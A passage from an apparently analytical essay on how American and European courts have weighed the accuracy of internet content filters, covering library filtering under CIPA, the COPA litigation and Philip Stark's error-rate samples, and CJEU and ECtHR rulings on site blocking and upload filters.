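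Even a low error rate can produce a very large number of errors. Greenville's filter wrongly blocked at least 87 sites in two weeks. At that rate, a thousand library systems would produce more than two million wrongful blocks a year, so the challengers' claim of "millions" was plausible even if the government's percentage was right.

### Why the filters failed strict scrutiny

The trial judges did not need to choose a denominator for the error rate. They held that a library offering internet access creates a public forum, a place the government opens for other people's speech, and that strict scrutiny applies when it shuts out particular content. Under that standard, Becker wrote, the filters' imprecision would be fatal "even if only a small percentage of sites blocked are erroneously blocked". The government could not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech, and it had produced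 no filter that blocked only unlawful speech.

The judges also found less restrictive alternatives, none of which required a filter for every patron. Libraries could publish rules and punish people who broke them, put children's terminals in view of staff, fit privacy screens or let patrons choose a filtered terminal. They could also run filtering software over their logs to find illegal sites afterwards, without blocking anything. The evidence for these methods was mixed. In Greenville, staff had tried tapping offenders on the shoulder, and many of the reference librarians left. But the government had the burden of proof and offered no data comparing libraries that filtered with libraries that did not. The filters also missed some of the sites they were meant to block, which further weakened the government's case.

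The government replied that close monitoring would restrict patrons more than a filter would, since librarians would be watching what people read. That is a serious objection to patrols and log checks, but it does not apply to privacy screens or optional filters.

### Unblocking on request

As a fallback, the government argued that a librarian could correct any mistake by unblocking the page or turning off the filter when a patron asked. The trial judges assumed that CIPA allowed this for all lawful material but still found it inadequate.

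Few patrons asked libraries to unblock sites. Greenville had received 28 requests since August 2000, Westerville fewer than 10 since 1999, and Fulton County about six a year. Like the low demand for blocking devices in *Playboy*, these figures could be read two ways, since patrons might have been content with the filters or too embarrassed to complain. This time the judges had evidence to help them decide. They already knew that these libraries' filters overblocked. Finnell's two weeks of records from Greenville contained three times as many wrongly blocked sites as the library had received requests in well over a year. Mark Brown, who had researched breast cancer surgery for his mother at a library, testified that he would have been too embarrassed to ask a librarian to disable a filter. Some patrons no doubt just found another page, but the numbers support the judges' view that few requests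 did not mean the filters were accurate.

Requests to unblock a site could also take from 24 hours to a week to decide at the libraries whose staff testified for the government. Staff there usually judged even adults' requests by whether the site was suitable for minors. Tacoma let patrons ask anonymously by email, which addressed embarrassment but not delay. Many libraries limited each person to half an hour or an hour online per day.

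Olson and colleagues answered that libraries had never promised privacy or speed. Patrons ask librarians for help all the time, and a book from another library can take weeks to arrive. The comparison is fair for someone who knows which book they want, but less convincing for a web page that a reader would have glanced at for 30 seconds.

### The Supreme Court changes the test

On 23 June 2003 the Supreme Court upheld CIPA by six votes to three (Hilden 2003, *A Recent Supreme Court Decision Allowing the Government to Force Public Libraries*). No opinion had majority support, and Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote for a plurality of four. He held that a library's internet terminals are not a public forum, because a library provides them to help people find suitable information, not to give web publishers an audience. Strict scrutiny therefore did not apply. Congress had viewed internet access the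 same way, as "no more than a technological extension of the book stack", according to the government's earlier filing in *United States v. ALA* (Olson, McCallum and colleagues).

Rehnquist reasoned that because most libraries do not stock pornography, "Congress could reasonably impose a parallel limitation" on the internet access it helped to fund (quoted in Walsh, 2003). A library that disagreed could refuse the money and offer unfiltered access at its own expense. The trial judges had identified an obvious weakness in the comparison with books. A librarian chooses a book after some review of its quality, but nobody at the library has reviewed most of the web, or most of what a filter blocks. The government's best reply was that applying strict scrutiny would be perverse, because a library that offered only a short list of approved sites would face an easier test than one that offered nearly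 everything. Westerville had tried such a list for children, with 2,000 to 3,000 sites, and dropped it after three years, partly because it was too confining.

Rehnquist did not dispute that filters overblock, but he wrote that any constitutional difficulty disappeared because patrons could easily have the filter disabled. He relied on Solicitor General Theodore Olson's assurance to the Court that adults would not have to explain why they wanted it off. He dismissed the concern that patrons might be embarrassed to ask, because in his view the Constitution does not guarantee a right to use a library without embarrassment.

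Justices Kennedy and Breyer supplied the other two votes in separate opinions. Kennedy's decision depended on whether a librarian would unblock material for an adult without significant delay. If a particular library could not or would not do so, its patrons could challenge the law as applied to them. Breyer applied a test of intermediate strictness, which asked whether the harm to speech was out of proportion to the benefits, given the alternatives. He thought the burden of asking a librarian was small, and he saw no clearly better alternative. CIPA provided the kind of default protection he had favoured in *Playboy*, while letting adults opt out.

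Justice Stevens dissented because he thought Congress should have left the choice of filters to local libraries. He relied on the findings about both kinds of error, and he objected that patrons cannot know whether a blocked page is worth asking a librarian to unblock. Justice Souter, joined by Justice Ginsburg, rejected the comparison with buying books. A library that declines to buy a book saves money and shelf space, but it saves neither by blocking a page it already receives. Souter also noted that CIPA said librarians "may" disable the filter, not that they must. He would not have dissented if adults could get an unfiltered terminal simply by asking. Eight of the nine justices would therefore have accepted a filter that any adult could have a librarian switch off, but they disagreed about whether CIPA guaranteed one.

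### What became of the findings

The Supreme Court left the trial judges' findings in place but used them differently. Presser and colleagues pointed out that the government had never argued that any of those findings were clearly wrong. The finding that filters were a "relatively cheap and effective" way to keep out pornography had barely helped the government at trial, but Breyer relied on it to uphold the law. The finding that filters blocked thousands of innocent pages had decided the case in 2002. A year later, it showed only that patrons needed a remedy, which they could get by asking a librarian.

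The evidence about alternatives carried almost no weight with the plurality, because a library with ordinary discretion over its collection does not have to choose the least restrictive method. The denominator dispute also lost its importance, because a filter that wrongly blocks 5 per cent of pages is legally little different from one that wrongly blocks 1 per cent if an adult can have it removed at once. Rehnquist did not dispute the finding that patrons were too embarrassed to ask, but said their reluctance was not a constitutional injury.

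Delay in unblocking still mattered, at least to Kennedy. The trial record already included evidence of libraries that took up to a week to answer requests and judged adults' requests by what was fit for children. Walsh reported that legal experts saw room for further challenges. Under Kennedy's approach, a patron bringing a challenge would need evidence of how long unblocking took and how often the library refused, but could succeed without measuring the filter's error rate.

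## The Child Online Protection Act: filters tested against a criminal law, 1998 to 2009

In June 2003 the Department of Justice persuaded the Supreme Court that Congress could require filters in libraries. Nine months later, in a case about the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), it argued before the same justices that filters were not good enough. COPA was a criminal law that Congress had passed in 1998 to keep children away from online pornography. The challengers again proposed filters as a less restrictive alternative, so the ACLU had to defend filters after its side had called them ineffective in the library case.

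### A crime with a defence for age checks

COPA replaced the law that the Supreme Court had struck down in *Reno*. The new law made it a crime to knowingly post material "harmful to minors" on the Web, for commercial purposes, where anyone under 17 could see it. The penalty was a fine of up to $50,000 and up to six months in prison. Congress adapted the definition from obscenity law. Material that was not already obscene counted as harmful only if it pandered to a sexual interest, showed sex or nudity in a way patently offensive for minors, and lacked serious value for them.

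A publisher had a defence if it had restricted children's access in good faith by one of these methods:

- requiring a credit card, debit account, adult access code or adult identification number
- accepting a digital certificate that verified age
- taking "any other reasonable measures that are feasible under available technology"

The last of these allowed for methods not yet invented. The Act did not say how often any method had to succeed. The trial judge, Lowell Reed, recounts in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Gonzales* (2007) that a House committee wanted commercial pornographers to put explicit pictures "behind the counter". But a publisher could use the defence only after being charged, and then had to prove that it qualified.

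The plaintiffs, who sued one day after the Act became law, included the online magazines Salon and Nerve, the condom shop Condomania and a sexual health site. None of them ran a pornography business. Reed suspended the Act in February 1999, and later rulings kept it from ever taking effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *3rd Circuit Invalidates Child Online Protection Act* (2008). So for the next ten years, lawyers compared filters, which anyone could buy and test, with a law that had never been in operation.

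### A gap in the evidence, and five-year-old facts

In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to keep the Act suspended and send the case back for trial. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, thought filters were clearly less restrictive than the Act because they work at the receiving end. Adults without children need not use them, parents can switch them off, and no publisher risks prison.

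He also thought filters might well protect children better than the Act. One witness had estimated that 40 per cent of the harmful material came from abroad, where the Act did not apply, and American sites could move there. Some children had their own credit cards and could get past card checks. Filters could also cover e-mail, which the Act did not. A commission created under the Act had scored the options for effectiveness, giving 7.4 to filters run by internet providers, 6.5 to filters on home computers, 5.9 to adult identification services and 5.5 to credit card checks.

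These were reasons to expect filters to do better, but the commission's scores were ratings and did not measure error rates. Reed had found in 1999 that neither side had offered evidence of how often filters blocked too much or too little. Kennedy called this a "serious gap in the evidence". Because the government had the burden of proof, it had to do more than point out that filters had flaws.

Reed's findings were also old. He had made them in February 1999, and the number of computers connected to the internet had since grown from about 37 million to 233 million. Kennedy thought "more and better" filters might now exist. Age checks might have improved too, and a new trial would let both sides update the record. Congress had also passed two laws since then that might count as less restrictive alternatives, one against misleading web addresses and one creating a child-safe domain.

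The age of the evidence favoured the challengers in this case, because the Act stayed suspended while the parties gathered newer evidence. Kennedy defended that result by comparing the harm each possible mistake would do. If the Court wrongly let the Act take effect, publishers might censor themselves rather than risk a trial. If it wrongly kept the Act suspended, no prosecutions would be disrupted, and the government could still enforce the obscenity laws.

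### Breyer's question: what does the Act add?

Justice Breyer dissented, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice O'Connor. He accepted strict scrutiny but thought the majority had misdescribed the choice. Parents could already buy filters when Congress passed the Act, and children were seeing pornography anyway, so he considered filters part of the situation Congress was trying to improve. "It is always less restrictive to do nothing than to do something," he wrote. He thought the Court should have compared filters alone with filters plus age checks.

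Breyer then listed the shortcomings of relying on filters alone. They let some pornography through, blocked some valuable pages, and cost a family about $40. They also depended on parents being able to decide what their children saw and enforce that decision, yet more than 28 million school-age children had both parents, or their only parent, in the workforce. At least 5 million were home alone at some point each week, and many would spend afternoons with friends whose parents were more lenient. Breyer quoted the ACLU's own 1998 testimony to Congress that filtering software did not effectively block the sites it was meant to block. He argued that even if every foreign site ignored the Act, age checks would still cover the 60 per cent of the material that was domestic.

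He weighed these gains against a burden he considered small. He read the Act as covering very little beyond obscenity, so it would not reach a guide to condoms or an essay on sexual shame. A trade association for commercial pornographers had told Congress that age checks of this kind were standard practice, and an adult could get an identification number for less than $20 a year.

Kennedy replied that nearly every restriction adds something to what already exists. That does not fully answer Breyer, who had said that added protection was only one step and that a court must still weigh the burden on speech and look for real alternatives. Kennedy's better answer was that Congress could go beyond the status quo by promoting filters, paying for their development and encouraging parents to use them. An official programme of that kind would help the parents Congress said it had in mind, those who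 wanted to supervise their children but could not.

Breyer objected that a court could strike down any law by imagining a generous enough programme. For example, the government could give every family a free computer with a filter installed and hire staff to train the parents. The Constitution, he wrote, cannot require the government to disprove "magic solutions". This is the strongest passage in the dissent, because the majority did not name a particular programme or estimate its cost or how many more parents would use a filter. Breyer's narrow reading of the Act is weaker. The Act's burden is modest only if Salon and Condomania had nothing to fear, and the lower courts had read the same words much more broadly.

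(Justice Scalia dissented separately. He thought strict scrutiny should not apply to commercial pornography at all, which would have made the filters irrelevant.)

### Philip Stark's samples

Breyer had asked what evidence remained for a trial. The Department of Justice responded by commissioning a study from Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, and subpoenaing Google, AOL, Microsoft's MSN and Yahoo for the data. Google fought its subpoena, and a court ordered it to hand over a sample of the pages in its index but no users' searches.

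Earlier testers had mostly gathered their own lists of sites, so it was unclear what their percentages represented. Stark drew random samples, and he sampled several populations because filters make different mistakes on different pages. As he explains in *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*, he sampled the Google and MSN indexes because they contain the pages people might find. He also sampled a week of searches on AOL, MSN and Yahoo, about 1.3 billion in total, to see what people did find. He used the 685 most popular searches on a commercial list to identify the pages people found most often.

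A team led by Paul Mewett, of the consultancy CRA International, tried to open 68,150 pages, of which 63,105 worked. It classed 1,382 as adult entertainment and 60,833 as having no nudity and no reference to sex. The other 890 fell in between and included pages that showed genitals for artistic or educational reasons. The team then tested 15 filter settings on these pages. The table gives results for the strictest setting, AOL's "Mature Teen", and for two others.

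| | Google index | MSN index | Sampled searches | Popular searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pages that were explicit | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| Share of explicit pages that were American | 44.2% | 56.7% | 88.4% | 87.4% |
| AOL Mature Teen: miss rate | 8.9% | 8.6% | 6.2% | 1.3% |
| AOL Mature Teen: overblocking rate | 22.6% | 23.6% | 12.5% | 19.6% |
| SafeEyes: miss rate | 16.2% | 15.2% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
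| SafeEyes: overblocking rate | 3.3% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 16.5% |
| Norton default: miss rate | 60.2% | 54.9% | 42.1% | 9.9% |
| Norton default: overblocking rate | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 4.8% |

Error rates varied widely between products. Norton's default setting missed more than half of the explicit pages in the indexes, while AOL's missed about one in eleven but blocked nearly a quarter of the clean ones. These results fit the trade-off that the library judges had described, but a parent choosing SafeEyes over MSN's pornography setting did not face it. SafeEyes made fewer errors of both kinds in both indexes and in the sampled searches. In Google's index, MSN's setting missed 16.8 per cent of the explicit pages and blocked 19.6 per cent of the clean ones.

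Every filter also missed less on popular searches than in the indexes. Reed's opinion suggests this was because filter companies checked lists of the most popular sites. This was sensible, since a child is far more likely to reach a popular page than a random one.

The government had paid for the study to expose the weaknesses of filters, but the challengers used it in their favor. During the trial, ACLU lawyer Chris Hansen told reporters that "filters are more than 90 percent effective, according to Stark", the Sun Journal reported. For pages in the indexes, only one of the 15 settings, AOL's Mature Teen, blocked more than 90 per cent.

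### The judge's findings on filters

Reed heard the evidence without a jury in October and November 2006, and in March 2007 he permanently barred the government from enforcing the Act. He found that filters had improved. Older products relied on lists of addresses, but many now also used what he called artificial intelligence to judge a page by its words, links, image sizes and layout when a user requested it. Most internet providers offered a filter, often free, and a typical parent could set one up in 10 or 15 minutes. He thought few children had the skill to get round one. No American mobile carrier yet offered an ordinary content filter for phones, although the five largest were seeking bids.

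His central finding was that filters "generally block about 95%" of sexually explicit material. He took the figure from Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who testified for the challengers. Stark was unimpressed by the studies she cited. None of the six he lists used a random sample, as far as he could tell, and an Australian one had tested at most 30 pages.

Stark's results support the 95 per cent figure only for popular searches, where 10 of the 15 settings reached it. No setting reached it in either index or in the sampled searches. Reed should have said that good filters block about 95 per cent of the explicit pages people find most often. That is still an impressive result, and it may be close to what matters for a child who stumbles on pornography, but it is less informative about a teenager who searches for something obscure.

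### The findings on age checks

Reed was much more critical of the age-checking methods that the Act accepted as a defence. He found no evidence of any product that reliably established a web user's age. Payment card companies prohibited sites from using cards for that purpose. The government's payments expert accepted that cards could not verify age. He estimated that about 22 per cent of people aged 12 to 17 could use one, though this excluded some prepaid cards. The challengers said that about half of minors had access to cards.

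Other companies checked a visitor's details against public records. Some needed only a name and address, which most children know for at least one parent. These companies charged sites 37 to 97 cents per check. Urban Dictionary, a free dictionary of slang, had about 40 million visitors in the first ten months of 2006, and without a bulk discount it would have owed between $14.8 million and $38.8 million. Reed also found that most visitors would leave a site rather than identify themselves, especially if they wanted to read about embarrassing topics.

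He concluded that the defence was effectively unavailable, because a card does not prove age and so asking for one does not really restrict children's access. In its 2008 petition to the Supreme Court, *Mukasey v. ACLU*, the U.S. Department of Justice objected that the Act protects any publisher who requires a card in good faith, whatever the card proves. The Department's reading is better, because the Act lists credit cards by name and sets no standard of accuracy. But it makes publishers safer by weakening the Act's protection of children, since a site could comply by using a check that at least a fifth of teenagers can pass.

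Reed treated filters and age checks unequally. He accepted that filters were imperfect and asked how much they blocked, but he dismissed age checks as unreliable without estimating how many children they would stop. By the government's figure, a card check might have stopped up to 78 per cent of teenagers. He can largely be excused, because the government had the burden of showing what the Act would achieve and, as he noted, had not done so.

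### How far each would reach

Stark's data allow a rough version of the comparison the Supreme Court had asked for. At most, the Act could have screened off every explicit page on an American site, and only if every American publisher obeyed, no site moved abroad and no child got past an age check. The combined rows below use Stark's figures for how many of the pages each filter missed were American.

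| Share of explicit pages kept from a child | Google index | MSN index | Sampled searches | Popular searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Act alone, working perfectly | 44% | 57% | 88% | 87% |
| AOL Mature Teen alone | 91% | 91% | 94% | 99% |
| AOL Mature Teen and the Act | 95% | 95% | 97% | 99.6% |
| Norton default alone | 40% | 45% | 58% | 90% |
| Norton default and the Act | 61% | 72% | 94% | 98% |

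In the indexes, the strictest filter performs far better than the Act would with perfect enforcement. About half of the explicit pages were foreign and so beyond the Act's reach, but a filter can block a page wherever it comes from. Norton's default setting performs worse than the Act even in the indexes. Reed allowed for this when he wrote that "all but the worst performing filters" were far more effective.

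The sampled searches give Reed's conclusion less support. Most of the explicit pages that turned up in real searches were American, so a perfect Act would have covered 88 per cent of them, a larger share than 11 of the 15 filter settings blocked. Reed set this evidence aside because he thought the indexes showed more accurately how much explicit material was foreign. That is right for the Web as a whole, but searches are a better guide to what a child will come across.

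He was also inconsistent in using different samples to assess the filters and the Act. The filter success rates he cited, "as high as nearly 99 percent", came from the popular searches, but he measured the Act's reach on the indexes, where about half of the pages were foreign. The Act could have reached 87 percent of the pages in the popular searches. On that sample, AOL's filter still does better than the Act, but by about 11 percentage points instead of nearly 50.

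In practice the Act would have done much worse than the table suggests. If the 22 per cent of teenagers with access to a card could all pass the checks, its reach in the sampled searches would have fallen from 88 to 69 per cent. Even that figure assumes every publisher obeyed the law, and nobody estimated how many would. Reed also doubted that prosecutors would enforce it widely. The government had brought fewer than 20 stand-alone obscenity prosecutions between 2000 and 2005, and in 1998 the Department of Justice had warned Congress that enforcing COPA could draw prosecutors away from more serious crimes.

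The combined rows allow a numerical answer to Breyer's question. In a home with the AOL filter, even a perfect Act adds only about 3.5 points in the indexes and the sampled searches. The figure for the Google index is a loose estimate because it depends on where roughly ten missed pages came from. In a home with Norton's default setting, the Act adds between 8 and 36 points. In a home with no filter, the Act's entire reach is a gain.

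### Why so much overblocking did not matter

The AOL filter missed few explicit pages but blocked many clean ones. In the indexes, it would block 22 or 23 clean pages for each explicit one, so only about 4 per cent of the pages it blocked would be explicit. That share rises to about 12 per cent for the sampled searches and nearly half for the popular ones, mostly because explicit pages are more common in those results. With SafeEyes, which blocked far fewer clean pages, the share would be about 22 per cent even in Google's index.

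These percentages depend on what Stark and Mewett counted as a mistake. They tested overblocking only on pages with no nudity and no reference to sex. This excluded lawful pages that filters are especially likely to block, such as sex education, nude art and medical advice, so the true overblocking rate could be higher. AOL's setting was also meant to block violent material, but if it correctly blocked a page about weapons, Stark and Mewett counted that as an error. The 4 per cent is therefore the share of blocked pages that were explicit, which is lower than the share that the filter was right to block.

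Reed rejected the study's overblocking rates for that second reason. He did not dispute that filters overblock, but never settled on a figure of his own. He repeated the library trial's results of roughly 5 to 11 per cent as overblocking rates, but these were shares of blocked sites, so they cannot be compared with Mewett's.

He gave two reasons for caring more about what filters missed. First, the Act was meant to keep explicit material from children, and misses worked directly against that purpose. Second, a parent who found that the filter had wrongly blocked a site could add it to a list of permitted sites. Some products also sent parents a report of what they had blocked, so parents could more realistically make such corrections than library patrons could.

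A third reason, which follows from Kennedy's opinion, is that parents choose a home filter and can turn it off, whereas Congress had imposed the library filters on adults. The trial judges in the library case could therefore strike down the law over a small overblocking rate, while Reed could tolerate a much larger one. This reasoning is persuasive for adults but less so for a 16-year-old who cannot open a page about contraception and has no say in the settings. The challengers had raised older minors' free-speech rights, but only against the Act, and Reed did not need to decide the point.

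Reed overlooked that overblocking also affects how well filters protect children, because parents may stop using a filter that keeps blocking homework. The U.S. Department of Justice made this argument in its petition, where it listed filters' errors among the reasons many parents would continue not to use them.

### Half of the homes had no filter

In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Mukasey* (2008), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit unanimously upheld Reed's decision. The government did not contest his factual findings, so the judges did not examine the 95 per cent figure or his choice between indexes and searches. They also did not consider whether the filters tested in 2005 and 2006 were still typical. The government argued instead that Reed had made the wrong comparison, since filters were already part of the status quo. The judges said the Supreme Court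 had rejected that argument in 2004.

The judges doubted Reed's conclusion that the Act's failure to cover foreign sites was a constitutional defect in itself. They suspected that Congress had simply been realistic about whom it could prosecute. They left the point undecided, but either way the omission made the Act less effective than a filter.

The government's best evidence was a survey in which only 54 per cent of parents used filters. The judges answered that this figure had risen 65 per cent in four years, and that most parents without a filter said they trusted their children and saw no need for one. At the hearing, the government had defended a "belt-and-suspenders" approach, with filters as the belt and the Act as the suspenders. The challengers' lawyer replied that if the belt works at least as well, the government cannot prosecute people for not wearing suspenders, and the judges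 agreed.

That is a good answer for a household that has a filter. Suppose that the 54 per cent of homes with filters all used AOL's strict setting and that every home had the same exposure. Filters alone would then stop about half of the explicit pages in the sampled searches. Adding a perfect Act would raise the total to about 93 per cent, and nearly all of the gain would go to homes without a filter. If the Act's age checks let through 22 per cent of children, the Act alone would still stop more than filters did, 69 per cent against 51. But if half of all children could pass, as the challengers' figure implied, it would stop only 44 per cent, less than filters. The result depends on how many publishers would obey, which the parties had no estimate of, and how many children could pass the checks, which they disputed.

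As in *Playboy*, the law also affects which homes count when measuring how well filters work. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit roughly followed Kennedy's view in *Playboy* and did not count a parent's decision against a filter as a failure. The U.S. Department of Justice thought the children in those homes deserved protection too. Its lawyers added that the Act should in fairness be compared with whatever Congress could do to encourage filters, and pointed to trial evidence that one such step, publishing reviews of rival products, would not increase filter use. Reed had made no finding on whether encouragement would increase use, even though the majority's answer to Breyer in 2004 had depended on it.

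Later research casts doubt on how well a filter's test results predict what children see. A post on the Interesting People mailing list describes a 2018 study of more than 18,000 people in Europe, about half of whom had a filter at home. The researchers found no significant difference between young people with and without filters in whether they had seen explicit material. This does not prove that filters are useless, because families that install them may differ from those that do not. But a child can avoid even a perfect filter on the family computer by using a phone or a friend's computer.

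The Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal in 2009, according to Media Coalition's *ACLU v. Mukasey*. That left Reed's permanent injunction in force, about ten years after he issued the preliminary one. The government never prosecuted anyone under the Act.

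## European courts on filters that block lawful material, 2011 to 2022

American courts considered home filters mainly as an alternative to punishing publishers. In the European cases, a copyright holder or a government wanted a company to install the filter, so the filter itself restricted speech. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law, came to hold that a filter must be accurate to be lawful, but it has not said how accurate.

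### Proportionality

European courts ask whether a restriction is proportionate, a test the CJEU set out in *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022). The restriction must suit a legitimate aim, it must be the least onerous of the suitable measures, and its harm must not be disproportionate to the aim. The second step is close to the American least-restrictive-means test, because an alternative counts only if it would be as effective as the challenged measure. The third step goes beyond the American test by letting a court reject a filter that blocks too much lawful speech for the good it does, even if nothing else would work as well.

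The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both intellectual property and expression, so in copyright cases the judges look for a "fair balance" between the two rather than presuming in favour of speech. A law that restricts a right must also itself contain safeguards against abuse, and the CJEU considers these more necessary when decisions are automated.

### Filtering a whole network

SABAM, a Belgian society that manages authors' and composers' copyrights, wanted the internet provider Scarlet to stop its customers from sharing copyrighted files. Scarlet refused to install a filter, and a Brussels appeals court sent questions to the CJEU, which answered them in *Scarlet Extended SA v Société belge des auteurs, compositeurs et éditeurs SCRL* (2011). The filter SABAM had in mind was Audible Magic, which computes a digital "fingerprint" of a file and compares it with fingerprints of copyrighted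 works.

The filter would have inspected all the traffic of all Scarlet's customers, indefinitely and at Scarlet's expense. The CJEU held that EU law did not allow such an order because it amounted to general monitoring, which an EU directive prohibits, and placed too great a burden on Scarlet's business and on its customers' right to protect their personal data. The court was also concerned that the filter "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" and so could block lawful communications.

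They supported this last point with a legal argument rather than test results for Audible Magic. Whether a transmission is lawful depends partly on exceptions to copyright, which vary between EU countries. Some works are out of copyright in some countries, and some authors post their work for free. A filter could therefore identify every song correctly and still block lawful files.

The headnote to *Case C-70/10* (2011), the Scarlet case, is worded more strongly and describes the filter as "unlikely" to distinguish lawful from unlawful material. Under either wording, the doubt counted against the filter. In *Ashcroft*, doubt about how well filters worked had helped the side proposing them, because the restriction at issue was a criminal law rather than a filter.

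Three months later the CJEU applied the same reasoning to Netlog, a social network that stored its users' material. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court found that an order to filter would not have balanced copyright fairly against the freedom to run a business, the protection of personal data and the freedom of information.

### Blocks that leak and blocks that spread

The CJEU was more tolerant of an order to block a single website. In *Judgment in Case C-314/12* (2014), two film companies wanted UPC Telekabel, an Austrian internet provider, to block kino.to, a site offering their films without permission. Wolters Kluwer's *CJEU in UPC Telekabel Wien* recounts that a Vienna court first ordered UPC to block the site's domain name and numeric addresses. The court thought these were the most effective methods, although people could easily circumvent them. An appeals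 court then told UPC to block the site by whatever reasonable means it chose.

The CJEU allowed this kind of order on two conditions. The block had to be "strictly targeted", so that it did not needlessly keep people from lawful information. It also had to prevent access to the films, or at least make access difficult and seriously discourage people from trying. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the judges accepted that a block might not stop infringement completely. Customers also had to be able to challenge the block in court.

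A block could therefore be lawful even if it let a good deal of infringing material through, but not if it needlessly blocked lawful material. Overblocking was an easy issue in this case because the Austrian court's question, as reproduced by EU Law Radar, concerned a site whose material was exclusively or predominantly there without permission.

Fortune (2020) reported that Russian authorities blocked Vladimir Kharitonov's site, Electronic Publishing News, in 2012 because it shared a numeric address with a site that had broken a law against promoting drug use. Blocking by numeric address was also one of the methods in the first Vienna order.

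Kharitonov took his case to the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), a separate court that applies the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the court held that Russia had violated his freedom of expression and his right to an effective remedy. The judges compared blocking an entire website to banning a newspaper or television station, and held that any indiscriminate block that interferes with lawful sites as a side effect is arbitrary. They ruled against Russia in three related cases the same day. Inforrm's *Four Russian cases on internet blocking* (2020) explains that these included "excessive" blocking, in which the authorities blocked a whole site because of one page or file.

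Kharitonov did not have to show how often Russia made such mistakes. The problem was a law that gave the telecoms regulator wide discretion and, as the ECtHR pointed out, did not require anyone to assess a block's impact. A regulator could use such an assessment to see what else it was about to block, but not to work out an error rate for the whole system.

A block can be easier to justify when users can get around it. In February 2026 the ECtHR rejected a complaint from a man in Ukraine who could not open certain Russian websites. According to EMR's *Recent Rulings from the CJEU and the ECtHR Impacting Media Services* (2026), the judges noted that similar services were available and that users could reach the blocked sites without legal risk through a VPN, which routes traffic through another network. Such a workaround does limit what users lose, but it also reduces whatever good the block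 does.

### Upload filters

The CJEU discussed accuracy most fully in the *Poland* case. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes services that host large amounts of users' material, such as video platforms, liable for infringing uploads. A platform can avoid liability by showing that it made its best efforts to get a licence and to keep out works that copyright holders had identified, and that it removed infringing material quickly after a notice and tried to stop it from coming back.

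Poland asked the CJEU to annul the directive's duties to keep works off platforms, arguing that they would force platforms to filter uploads. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents EU governments, replied that the directive did not require any particular technology. The court agreed with Poland that the duties required filtering in practice, because platforms had to check uploads in advance and, at the hearing, neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative to automatic tools. It therefore held the legislature responsible for the resulting restriction on speech.

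Poland also proposed keeping the duties to seek licences and act on notices but dropping the advance screening. The judges agreed that this would restrict speech less but said, without giving figures, that it would not protect copyright as effectively. Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe had explained in a non-binding opinion that people often uploaded a work again soon after a platform removed it. That is plausible, but he did not estimate how much more infringement filters would stop. Under American strict scrutiny, the government would have had to prove that the less restrictive alternative would be less effective.

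He also explained that upload filters make mistakes because they detect matching content but cannot determine whether its use is lawful. A film review may lawfully include a clip, for example, and a parody may lawfully reuse a song. In another of his examples, a record company registers its recording of a Chopin nocturne. The nocturne is out of copyright, but a tool that recognises melodies could then block a video of an amateur playing it. A tool sensitive enough to match a few seconds of sound makes such mistakes more likely.

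The CJEU upheld Article 17 largely because it already protects lawful uploads from being blocked. The article provides that cooperation between platforms and copyright holders "shall not result in the prevention of the availability" of such uploads. The court noted that platforms must achieve this result, whereas they need only make their best efforts to keep infringing works out. It also repeated the principle from *Scarlet* that a filter is incompatible with freedom of expression if it might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content. The Advocate General said the legislature had considered false positives "more serious" than false negatives.

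A tool that cannot recognise parody can meet this condition only if it is used for a simpler task. The CJEU held that the law cannot require a platform to block an upload if the platform would have to assess independently whether it was lawful. The Advocate General would have confined automatic blocking to exact copies and near-copies, such as a film with its image reversed or its speed changed. He suggested a threshold for how much of an upload must match before the tool blocks it. Ambiguous uploads would go online, and copyright holders who objected could send a reasoned notice. This approach would block fewer lawful uploads but let more infringing ones through.

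The judges also relied on procedural protections:

- Copyright holders must identify their works before a platform has to screen for them, and must justify requests to remove uploads.
- Users in every EU country can rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche, and platforms must tell them so.
- Platforms must handle complaints without undue delay, and a person must review them.
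- Users can take a dispute to an out-of-court body or a court.
- The European Commission must consult platforms, copyright holders and users' groups, and publish guidance.

France and Spain thought a complaints procedure was enough protection, so a platform could block every match and restore lawful uploads when users objected. The Advocate General disagreed, because many users would not know whether their use was lawful and so would not complain. Delay also matters, since few people want to watch a parody of a political scandal after the scandal has passed. The CJEU likewise treated the complaints procedure as an addition to the limit on blocking. In the United States, by contrast, compulsory library filters had been upheld because users could ask to have them switched off.

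### How accurate is "adequately"?

None of these judgments relied on a measured error rate or required anyone to produce one. In *Poland*, the CJEU upheld a law that depends on filters, but it cited no figure for how often they block lawful uploads.

The Advocate General came closest to a numerical standard. He thought a negligible number of false positives was acceptable but the error rate should be "as low as possible". He also thought platforms should not use the available tools for any type of work where they produced a significant rate of false positives. The judges cited other parts of his opinion but not this passage.

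His standard would also need to specify which lawful uploads the error rate is a percentage of. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform receives a million lawful uploads, of which 2,000 are parodies and reviews that reuse someone else's work. A filter wrongly blocks 1,800 of these and no other lawful upload. That is 0.18 per cent of all lawful uploads, but 90 per cent of the parodies and reviews. The second figure is the better test of Article 17, because those are the uploads that the exceptions protect.

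Platforms also have more reason to worry about missing infringing uploads than about blocking lawful ones. They are liable to copyright holders unless they prove that they made their best efforts, while Poland pointed out that the directive has no provision on their liability to users for wrongful blocking. The Advocate General answered that national law must provide for that liability, and that a platform that ignores users' rights should lose its protection from copyright claims. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) still expected platforms to rely on "error-prone upload filters". The directive entitles users' organisations to adequate information about how platforms apply these rules. That information could include error rates, but the CJEU did not say that it must.

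### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

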